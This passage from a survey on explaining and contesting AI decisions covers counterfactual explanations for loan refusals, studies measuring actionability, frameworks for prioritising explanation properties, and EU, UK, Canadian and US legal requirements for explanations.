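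Even so, the absurdity does not prove that the refusal was wrong, because the approval at 1,382 could be the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a constructed model that doubles low probabilities of repayment, where the correct policy is to approve people whose true probability is at least 50%. Someone with a true probability of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while a similar person at 26% gets 52% and is approved. The error that the counterfactual reveals is the second person's approval.

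LIME can reveal a conflict with a different rule of thumb, that a favourable factor should not lower someone's chances. In the same model, the estimate falls as the true probability rises above 50%. For someone whose true probability is 60%, LIME would correctly show that an improvement lowers the estimate. But that person's estimate is still 80%, and approving them is right, as it is for everyone between 50% and 70%. The conflict proves only that some of the estimates are wrong.

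Anchors, the method that finds conditions sufficient to settle the model's output, can conflict with people's own views about what is sufficient. Suppose the rule "refuse long loans to applicants with weak bank accounts" matches the model's output in 95% of the similar cases it covers, and someone knows that ample savings should always be enough for approval. If more than 5% of all similar cases meet the conditions of both rules, they cannot all be exceptions to the model's rule, so the model must wrongly refuse some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, proves an error only somewhere nearby. But in their counterexample, the person does not meet the conditions of the rule of thumb. If the savings rule is correct, an applicant with ample savings could use it to show that their own refusal was wrong, without needing the anchor.

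### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear directly on the decision itself. One is disagreement between models that are equally accurate, which an earlier section described for their explanations and which can also affect their decisions. Suppose ten equally good models come from the same development process, and for this applicant six produce a refusal and four an approval. Whichever decision is correct, at least four models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

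Probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares (approvals or refusals)

The figure is an average over all the models the lender might have picked, so it does not give the probability that a particular refusal is wrong. If refusing is correct, the mistaken models are the four that would have approved the loan. The disagreement between models is therefore a good reason for a person to review the case, but not enough on its own to reverse the decision.

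Applicants have a stronger case when the decision relied on wrong data. If an applicant can prove five years in the job instead of the recorded two, the score becomes 22, and the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To build this case, applicants need to see the data in their file and try out corrected values in the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

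The third kind is a fact that the model does not use. A student accused of cheating can show the professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Similarly, a loan applicant could show that a recent job change came with a permanent contract. But the lender has no formula for such facts, so the applicant has to explain why they matter, and the outcome depends on negotiation.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of additional facts with a proof that more evidence cannot increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, if the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. However, the proof works only if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Suppose the lender instead requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 182 of 200 applicants with identical data (91%) would repay. The lender approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. If a new fact then divides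 them into two groups of 100, in which 97 and 85 people would repay, the lender approves the first group and refuses the second, making 3 wrong approvals and 85 wrong refusals. This may still benefit the lender, because a default costs more than a lost customer. A single applicant loses nothing by offering a favourable fact, but applicants as a group may not benefit when lenders collect more data about everyone.

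Providing all this evidence would be expensive, because lenders would have to train several models and answer individual submissions. They would also risk revealing trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence, the right to contest a decision, which European law grants in some cases, could become meaningless. They question whether an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all.

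### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more meets this standard, even though the oddity does not prove the refusal wrong. The two papers are therefore more compatible than they first appear.

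Huang and Grote examine three ways a decision can go wrong, beginning with discrimination. A counterfactual such as "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough grounds to demand a review. But recourse methods avoid such counterfactuals because nobody can act on them, so a program that generates only actionable advice will tend to leave out the most useful evidence of discrimination.

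It is also hard to know which counterfactuals to check. A model might reject a Black woman who would get an interview if both her race and her sex were changed, even though changing either alone would make no difference. Two such characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Testing every combination would still miss discrimination through a substitute such as a postcode. Some cases also need evidence from outside the model. Kyle Behm, a job seeker with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To show discrimination, he would have to establish that a better test result would have got him an interview, and also that his illness caused the result and had little bearing on the work.

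A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues call a neglected fact. From the counterfactual, he can tell which pattern to challenge, but he needs medical knowledge to see that it does not apply to him.

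Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. The applicant who has worked in the job for five years would notice the mistake if the letter mentioned four years and four months, but not if it mentioned an income of €44,000. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm that their data are correct, which takes less work than any explanation method and finds errors more reliably.

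For the other cases, they propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. This would prevent the organisation from choosing only harmless counterfactuals and let people use what they know about their own lives. A summary of how the model works would help them decide what to ask, and so would a case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. A case worker who knew about Behm's illness, for example, might suggest asking about the personality test.

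The number of questions would have to be limited, because the answers could reveal the model or other people's data. With the loan formula, someone could work out the whole formula from four well-chosen queries that returned exact scores. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less. Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers would cost money and that privileged people might be better at using the answers to manipulate their data. They support their proposal with philosophical argument and invented or known cases, so we don't yet know whether people would find more mistakes this way.

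### Measuring actionability

*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. The researchers reviewed questionnaires from other fields, including one for patient leaflets, and condensed 22 questions into seven.

They tested the tool on 165 online workers in the United States, who read invented cases about loans or about employees who might resign. The workers saw three kinds of explanation. A prototype describes a typical case, a counterfactual describes the change needed, and a directive explanation adds steps for achieving it. One group chose the more actionable of two explanations without being given a definition. They preferred directives to counterfactuals and counterfactuals to prototypes. The other group rated explanations with the seven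 questions. The table shows where directives scored significantly higher than counterfactuals:

| The information… | Loans | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| is clear and easy to understand | No | No |
| helps me understand the reasons | Yes | No |
| is relevant to my circumstances | No | No |
| is socially appropriate | No | No |
| lets me correct misunderstandings about me | No | No |
| lets me identify a feasible action | No | No |
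| lets me break an action into steps | Yes | Yes |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the tool distinguishes levels of actionability. Most of its questions separate directives from prototypes, but only the question about steps consistently separates directives from counterfactuals. Users should look at the answers to each question separately, as the researchers did, instead of adding them up.

The tool measures perceived actionability, since none of the participants had a real loan at stake. Advice to find a new job that pays €44,000, with steps for doing so, could score well on all seven questions and still lead to a second refusal. Measuring responsiveness shows whether a change would work, but not whether the applicant can see how to make it. A lender would need to check both perceived actionability and responsiveness, and ideally also count how many people got a loan after following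 its advice.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl define action more broadly in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026). They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, who worked through a scenario with a mock-up of an AI system. The doctors chose a drug dose and the teachers placed students in courses. The researchers used the interviews to catalogue 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people would take with it. Thirteen actions involve the AI system, such as requesting more information, and 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with one's own knowledge.

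Developers can use the catalogue to state what action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take that action. For example, the developers of a system that scores children's risk of harm might expect welfare workers to change which cases they investigate. If the workers mainly want to discuss the score with colleagues, the developers could add information to help them do that.

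Mental actions came up about 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 200 for actions involving the system and 270 for actions outside it. Mental actions matter because a doctor who thinks of another treatment has gained something even before prescribing it. But the catalogue's definition is so broad that an explanation can easily count as actionable. For example, one doctor mentioned trusting the system more, which is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

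All 14 participants were professionals who would use an AI system to make decisions about other people, so the catalogue is weak evidence of what patients, students or loan applicants need. But one category applies to them directly. Participants wanted to know how to report a problem, what would happen next and how long it would take. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes, and a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system. A refused applicant with a mistake in their file needs the same information, and a lender can include it in the refusal letter without using any explanation method.

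## How do a person's role and the possible harm change the list?

A developer looking for faults in a loan model can use a long technical explanation that most refused applicants could not follow. The possible harm also matters, because a wrong diagnosis can be fatal, unlike a poor film recommendation. In several frameworks, the properties an explanation needs most therefore depend on the reader's role, the possible harm or both.

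Krutský and colleagues present a flowchart for choosing which properties to prioritise in the eight high-risk areas in the EU's AI Act. One branch starts from the area in which an organisation uses the system, and the other from the role of the person who will read the explanation. Both lead to a selection from six properties: faithfulness, stability, comprehensibility to lay readers, verifiability, actionability and scalability (whether the explanation is practical to compute for large models). All six are relevant to every system, but faithfulness is always a priority because an explanation that misrepresents the model is useless at best.

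### From the area of use to the kind of impact

The first branch sorts applications by their main impact on people:

| Main impact | Examples | Priorities besides faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Critical infrastructure, medical diagnosis, detecting forged documents at a border | Stability, verifiability |
| Surveillance | Face recognition in a search for a suspect, monitoring workers' efficiency | Comprehensibility |
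| Access to rights or resources | Visa applications, filtering CVs, loans, automated grading | Verifiability, actionability |
| Influence on behaviour | Personalised learning paths, election campaigns, chatbots | Actionability |

Where safety is at stake, people need reliable explanations that they can compare with expert reasoning. People under surveillance should be able to understand the decisions a system makes about them. Decisions about access also draw on expert knowledge, and people who are denied access need feedback they can act on. People whose behaviour a system influences may want to steer the system or avoid its influence.

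A single area can involve several kinds of impact. In education, a system that watches for cheating is surveillance, one that grades essays affects access, and one that chooses a student's next lesson influences behaviour. Whoever uses the flowchart has to judge which is the main impact.

The branch distinguishes between kinds of harm but not by how severe the harm is. Krutský and colleagues class both facial analysis at a shop's checkout and face recognition in a police search as surveillance. Both therefore get the same priorities, although a mistake at the checkout might cause an embarrassing conversation and a mistake in the police search could lead to an arrest.

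### From the role to the purpose

The other branch links each role to one or more purposes, and each purpose to two properties:

| Purpose | Main reader | Priorities besides faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the decision against expertise | Deployer | Stability, verifiability |
| Understand how to change the decision | Decision subject | Comprehensibility, actionability |
| Check compliance with regulation | Auditor | Verifiability, scalability |
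| Improve the model | Provider | Actionability, scalability |

Checking a decision requires stability. Experts rarely change their minds over trivial details, so an explanation that changes with such details is hard to compare with their judgement. Auditors and providers need scalability because they work with models of all sizes.

The final list combines the two branches:

Priorities = faithfulness + properties for the impact + properties for the purpose

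For the refused loan applicant, the impact (access) adds verifiability to the list, the purpose (changing the decision) adds comprehensibility, and both add actionability. With faithfulness, that makes four priorities. The omission of stability is hard to defend. In the German credit example from an earlier section, a second run of SHAP replaced all three main reasons for classing an applicant as a bad risk. An applicant who spends a year acting on the first set of reasons needs a stable explanation as much as a doctor does.

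Actionability also means different things in different parts of the flowchart. A provider needs to know how to change the model, while an applicant needs to know how to change their own circumstances. The explanation "You would have received the loan with €14,000 more income" helps the applicant but doesn't help the provider work out what to repair. An organisation looking for an "actionable" method therefore has to specify who should be able to act on the explanation.

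### Exam proctoring, step by step

Krutský and colleagues demonstrate the flowchart with a system that watches students through a camera and estimates whether they are cheating. The system belongs to education, and they consider surveillance its main impact, which puts comprehensibility on the list. The explanations are for a school considering the system. As a deployer, the school could want to check the system's decisions, check compliance or improve the model. Early in the project, it mainly wants to see whether the decisions fit what its staff know about cheating, which adds stability and verifiability. Together with faithfulness, these make up the school's four priorities.

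The choice of method also depends on the model. If a single neural network turns the video directly into a verdict, the school may be limited to saliency maps. Krutský and colleagues consider such maps understandable, verifiable and potentially faithful, so the school would look for the most stable of the faithful methods.

If the school can still influence the choice of model, Krutský and colleagues suggest a two-stage system. The first stage extracts facial features from the video, and the second uses them to detect cheating. The second stage can produce counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would not have flagged the student if the student had looked away for less than ten seconds. The researchers consider counterfactuals faithful, verifiable and easy to understand, and would look for a stable way to generate them.

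The two-stage system seems the better choice. A teacher can judge a statement about ten seconds, but if a saliency map highlights a student's eyes, the teacher cannot tell whether the system reacted to the direction of the student's gaze or to their glasses. Some saliency methods produce similar maps even after researchers randomise the network's weights, so the description "potentially faithful" needs testing before a school relies on it.

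Classifying proctoring only as surveillance is less convincing, because a student wrongly found guilty of cheating can lose a qualification, so proctoring also affects access to rights or resources. Adding that category would add actionability, and the school's list would then contain every property except scalability. A school monitoring hundreds of video feeds at once would probably want scalability too. The flowchart therefore narrows an organisation's choice less as the organisation recognises more impacts and purposes.

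Actionability would not be enough for the accused student either. Advice to keep looking at the screen might prevent a false alarm in the next exam, but the student wants the school to withdraw this verdict. Getting it withdrawn requires a process for objections, which none of the six properties covers.

The example also combines the needs of two readers, listing comprehensibility for the students and stability and verifiability for the school. A single method for both may be a poor compromise. The school could instead check the system with detailed explanations and give a student a short account of what the camera recorded and when.

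Krutský and colleagues give a reason for each link between an impact or purpose and a property, but they did not test the links in a user study. Another team could reasonably draw some of the links differently.

### Duties that grow with the severity of harm

Canada's federal government scales its requirements to how serious and lasting the harm could be. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels.

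The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make systems and their impacts more transparent, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows a draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which may differ in detail from the final text:

| Level | Likely impact | Explanation | Expert review | Final decision |
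|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | General explanation on a public website | None | The system may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | At least one expert | The system may decide |
| III | High, difficult to reverse | As at level II | At least one expert | A human must decide |
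| IV | Very high, irreversible | As at level II | At least two experts | A human must decide |

The general explanation describes the system's role in the decision, its input data, the criteria it applies and the results of any audits. The individual explanation gives the reason for the decision in plain language. It names the main factors, for instance by describing a scoring system or the weights of certain factors, and states how officials used the system's output. People must also be told how they can challenge the decision.

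The draft would also require departments to tell people about a system at any level before it makes a decision. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* did not require this notice for level I systems.

The required explanation changes with severity only once, between levels I and II. Above level II, greater harm brings more human involvement, more expert review and approval from a higher authority. A good argument for this is that explanations did not stop clinicians from following a biased model in the *JAMA* experiment, so a better explanation offers little protection against irreversible harm. But those clinicians made the final decisions themselves, which suggests that expert review and the directive's testing requirements matter more than having a human make the final decision.

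No level requires a more faithful or more stable explanation than another. The phrase "principal factors" is also open to interpretation, since the main factor behind a refusal can depend on which group a lender compares the applicant with. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* likewise criticised an earlier version of the directive for not making clear what counts as a "meaningful explanation". The draft's detailed list of contents partly addresses this, but a department could include everything on the list and still describe its model wrongly.

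The flowchart and the Canadian directive could complement each other. The directive's levels would separate the shop's camera from the police search, and the flowchart would show which qualities each explanation needs. A school using the proctoring system would have to ask how hard it is for a student to recover from a false accusation. If it is very hard, the Canadian approach would not allow the system to issue the verdict.

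### Five circumstances in the UK guidance

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national institute for data science, developed the guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It covers decisions that organisations make about individuals with the help of AI. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. According to a notice on the guidance, it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

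The guidance varies the content of an explanation more than its qualities. An organisation can explain the reasons for a decision (rationale), who is responsible for it, which data it used, how the organisation ensured fairness, how safe and accurate the system is, and what the decision will mean for the person. ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* describes five circumstances that affect which of these should come first:

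| Factor | What to consider | Examples of priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The setting, such as health care or criminal justice | Safety where lives are at risk, fairness where discrimination is a concern |
| Impact | How seriously the decision affects the person and society | Fairness, safety and consequences if the impact is high |
| Data | Whether the data describe behaviour or the body | Rationale, data and fairness for behaviour, consequences and safety for the body |
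| Urgency | How soon someone has to act | Consequences and safety |
| Audience | What the readers know and whether they need adjustments | Rationale for people who know the subject, responsibility for others |

The data factor is particularly useful for the refused loan applicant because the lender's data describe circumstances that the applicant can partly change. The guidance therefore favours explaining the reasons, the data and the fairness of using them. A list of the data would also let the applicant spot an error, such as the wrong job tenure.

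The guidance is less convincing on bodily data. It assumes that people are less likely to disagree with an output based on such data, because a patient cannot easily change a diagnosis that rests on their genes. This rules out recourse, but the patient may still need to contest the diagnosis if, for example, a laboratory mixed up two samples. To do so, they need to know which test the diagnosis relied on.

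Unlike the flowchart, the guidance does not turn its factors into a definite list. The ICO writes that there is no hard and fast rule about impact and recommends discussing each case with people from different fields. Proctoring therefore doesn't have to fit into a single category, but two schools could follow the same advice and give their students quite different explanations.

The factors come from research that included members of the public. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* describes "citizen juries" of individuals and separate roundtables with organisations. The organisations mostly felt technically able to explain their systems. They worried more about the cost, revealing commercial secrets and people using explanations to game the system.

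### What experts and users say they need

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, how important 12 properties are for different uses of an explanation. Each expert considered one of five systems, which gave advice on investments, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk that an offender would reoffend. They rated every property from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for up to six uses, such as improving the model or auditing it.

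The other survey covered 32 online workers who owned financial assets. They considered only the investment system. Most knew little about explainable AI, so they first completed a training task for each property. The researchers left out model improvement because few of them had experience with it.

The table shows the experts' average ratings for four of the uses. "Openness about limits" means the explanation states its limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds.

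| Property | Improve the model | Assess what the system can do | Support a decision | Audit the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Openness about limits | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Certainty | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
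| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.03 |

Faithfulness had the highest overall average in both surveys, which supports including it in every list. But the experts ranked it fourth for assessing what a system can do. One explained that leaving out some details may help people who are new to a system.

Completeness changed most, from third of the 12 properties for auditing to last for supporting a decision, while faithfulness stayed above 4 for both. An auditor has to know about everything the model uses, but someone making one decision may need only the part that matters to it. A hospital, for example, might accept an incomplete explanation at the bedside but should not accept a false one. This is a further reason to keep completeness separate from faithfulness, although Krutský and colleagues merge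 it into faithfulness.

The ratings support some of the flowchart's other links more than others. The proctoring school was assessing a system before using it. For that purpose, the experts rated comprehensibility at 4.20 and stability at 4.00, which supports including both on the school's list. For improving a model, however, the flowchart prioritizes actionability and not stability, while the experts ranked stability second and actionability only seventh. A developer who gets a different explanation on each run cannot tell which fault to repair. The survey did not cover scalability or verifiability, so it cannot be used to test those links.

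The experts also wanted explanations to state their own limits and the model's certainty, whatever the use. Krutský and colleagues treat certainty as part of faithfulness and have no separate property for openness about limits. An organisation that follows their flowchart could therefore overlook two of the properties these experts valued most.

Experts and online workers differed most clearly on personalisation, the tailoring of an explanation to a reader's needs and preferences. When the goal was to adjust how a system behaves, workers rated it 4.09 and experts 2.94. When the goal was to make a decision, workers also cared less about interactivity than experts did. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer getting the right explanation straight away to having to question the system. The experts' low rating for personalisation is similar to the view of Krutský and colleagues, who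 dropped "context", the fit between an explanation and its user, because they considered it already covered by the user's role. The workers' ratings suggest that knowing a user's role may not be enough to tailor an explanation to them.

The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between types of system, which seems to contradict the ICO's view that the domain is perhaps the most important factor. But only about seven experts considered each system, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. All five systems also gave advice on important decisions, so the result does not show that a film recommendation needs the same explanation as a diagnosis.

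The surveys had small samples and measured opinions about imagined tasks. No participant took part as someone a system had turned down, and the researchers' list of uses did not include contesting a model. The ratings therefore offer little evidence about the flowchart's priorities for decision subjects.

### Clinicians and nuclear workers

The flowchart has no separate role for the person who works with a system every day. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that Langer and colleagues proposed in 2021, with five groups of stakeholders: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Krutský and colleagues cite the same model but use "deployer" for both the organisation that sets up a system and the professional who reads its output.

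Hummel and colleagues show why the difference matters with a system being developed for intensive-care units. When a unit is full and new patients arrive, a coordinator has to decide who can move to another ward. The system helps by predicting how much longer each patient will need intensive care. The hospital, as the deployer, needs to know whether the predictions are reliable overall. The coordinator needs to know whether to believe the prediction for a particular patient, probably at short notice. A patient who has to move may want to know the medical reason and who made the choice.

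The needs of such users are easy to overlook. Hummel and colleagues point out that the AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers and rarely addresses the clinicians who use a system, although it requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively.

Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 nuclear industry stakeholders for *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* They presented scenarios, asked what information the stakeholders would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Responding to a concrete situation is easier than rating abstract properties, but 16 people are too few to establish how common each need is.

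Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, plan to build on that study. They describe a design, not yet implemented, for a robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste. If the robot changes its route, its operator might ask why it went to one point rather than another, and the robot could reply that it had detected an obstacle. A safety inspector might instead ask why the robot cannot go to a point that is too close to a waste drum. To answer, the robot would test the instruction without moving and report which safety rule prevents the move.

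According to the flowchart, the operator and the inspector need almost the same properties. Both need stability and verifiability for safety, and the inspector's purpose adds only scalability. But a list of properties does not specify which question the explanation should answer, and the question must be stated as well. The inspector wants to know about an action the robot has not taken, so an explanation of its last detour would be useless to them, however stable and verifiable it was.

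Urgency can change how much detail an explanation should give, even when the reader and the question stay the same. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a robot should give shorter explanations in an emergency, when reading a long one could take up the time needed to prevent an accident. Urgency is one of the five factors in the UK guidance but does not appear in the flowchart.

### Are roles too coarse?

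Harini Suresh and colleagues objected in 2021 that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they want. Their alternative, as Liao and colleagues report it, describes each person's knowledge and aims separately. People in the same role can want different things, and people in any role might want to look for bias in a model, for example.

The people who complained about Germany's SCHUFA score were all decision subjects. A clearer list of factors would help those who did not know what had lowered their score, but not those who objected to a criterion they already knew.

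Krutský and colleagues partly answer this question with a flowchart in which the properties depend on the purpose, and the role only suggests which purposes are likely. A deployer can choose among three purposes, and the researchers assume that people in any role may have knowledge against which to check a decision. For example, the applicant whose file lists the wrong job tenure knows more about their own career than the lender does. If this applicant also wants to check the decision, the flowchart adds stability to the four earlier priorities. But it doesn't prompt the lender to consider this purpose, since the decision subject's main purpose is to change the decision.

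The objection about knowledge is harder to answer, because the flowchart sets the same priorities for a refused applicant who works as an accountant and one who has trouble reading the refusal letter. Hummel and colleagues cite a scheme by Mohseni and colleagues that divides users into novices, data experts and AI experts, because one explanation is unlikely to suit all of them.

Dividing people into more detailed roles helps only up to a point. McDermid and colleagues list eight groups. They separate people who are directly affected by a system's output from expert users, who are affected only indirectly, because they may be legally and morally accountable for acting on it. Roles can overlap, as when a car driver is both a user and an affected person. McDermid and colleagues also consider whether someone needs an explanation before, during or after a decision. An accident investigator always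 arrives afterwards and so depends on stored explanations, but Krutský and colleagues dropped storage as a requirement. McDermid and colleagues based their categories on their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to check them.

Roles are practical to plan around because a lender knows in advance that it will write to refused applicants, but not how much each of them understands. The ICO generally recommends accommodating the most vulnerable people. For the lender, that could mean testing its standard letter on applicants who know little about credit and offering the full calculation to anyone who asks. The lender could also ask each applicant whether they want to know how to qualify next time, check the data or object to the decision. Their answer would be a better guide to the explanation they are owed than their role is.

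## What does the law require of an explanation?

In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of some decisions that involve AI, but no statute lists the properties it must have. The laws use words such as "meaningful" and "clear", and courts and researchers have had to work out what these mean for a credit score or a rejected job application. The main rules differ in who owes the explanation and to whom:

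| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation that uses the personal data | Person the data describe | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences of an automated decision | Since 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Same organisation | Same person | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Since 2018 |
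| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | Consumer | Clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment | Since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Staff who oversee the system | The means to interpret and override its output | From 2 December 2027 |
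| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person the decision harms | Clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Refused applicant | Specific main reasons | Since the 1970s |

The AI Act dates are for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply from 2 August 2028.

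### Decisions that a computer makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a refusal of credit. People can ask for a human to intervene in such a decision, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

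The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71. Recitals give the reasons for a law and are not binding, so scholars have disagreed about whether the right exists. Fresz and colleagues argue that it follows from the binding articles, because the GDPR aims to let people exercise their rights effectively.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of this dispute. In the SCHUFA case (December 2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. Because SCHUFA calculated the score but the bank made the decision, it seemed that neither had to explain the calculation. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a credit bureau cannot avoid the GDPR's duties by leaving the final decision to a bank.

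The ruling left open how much an explanation must contain. Priit Pikamäe, the Advocate General who advised the court, wanted it to cover both the method of calculation and the reasons for the particular result. National courts often required less. The general weights of the factors do not show what decided an individual case, but *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only those weights and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

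In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that people in this position can demand to know the procedure and principles that the credit assessor actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

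"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful, and "concise and intelligible" requires it to be compact and comprehensible. For the refused loan applicant, the court's suggestion could mean a counterfactual explanation such as "With €14,000 more income you would have received the loan." But the court said only that such information might be sufficient, so a lender cannot be sure that one sentence like this will always satisfy the law.

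### Trade secrets in court

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal how their scoring works. Górski reviews European cases in which people used the GDPR to demand source code, algorithms or scoring formulas. The courts generally concluded that companies need not give people enough information to recalculate their own scores. A company could describe the types of data, the main factors and the role of automation, and keep the exact weights secret.

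US courts have also protected trade secrets. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a score from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, although its owner kept the method secret. Górski notes that the sentence had a rationale separate from the score.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling limits the trade secret defence. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. A judge can check whether the explanation matches the formula, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

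### Credit decisions that involve a person

The GDPR's rules depend on the decision being automated. If a loan officer considers the score alongside other evidence and often departs from it, the applicant may have no claim under them. The new Consumer Credit Directive closes this gap for consumer loans because its rights apply whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. The consumer can ask the lender to explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

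Górski points out that "logic" remains vague. It could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to a complete set of formulas. The directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, so the Dun & Bradstreet ruling will probably guide its interpretation too.

### What the AI Act adds

Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the AI Act place duties on the provider and give the refused applicant nothing directly. Article 11 requires the provider to document how the system works so that authorities can check its compliance. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes interpreting its output correctly and staying alert to over-reliance. The experiments with clinicians suggest that supplying explanations alone will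 not achieve this oversight.

Article 86 of the Act entitles affected people to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies only to systems listed in Annex III and exempts the critical infrastructure systems in the annex's second point. These systems are safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The exemption is easier to defend for a system that balances a power grid than for one that chooses which households to disconnect. Article 86 also excludes medical devices, because the Act treats them as regulated products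 and doesn't list them in Annex III. A rejected job applicant could therefore use Article 86, but a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic device generally could not.

The EU AI Act does not specify how detailed the explanation has to be. The consumer organisation BEUC wants it to let people challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Recital 171 supports this view, since it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. A lender that answered "our AI system assessed your income, debt and employment" would name the main elements but give the applicant little to challenge.

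Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski argues that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring at all, but this goes too far because the Consumer Credit Directive, for example, does not cover mortgages. A mortgage applicant whose bank used a credit-scoring system might still need Article 86.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

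Sources disagree about when the right to an explanation takes effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) states that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) states that its practical reach depends on the later date for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027.

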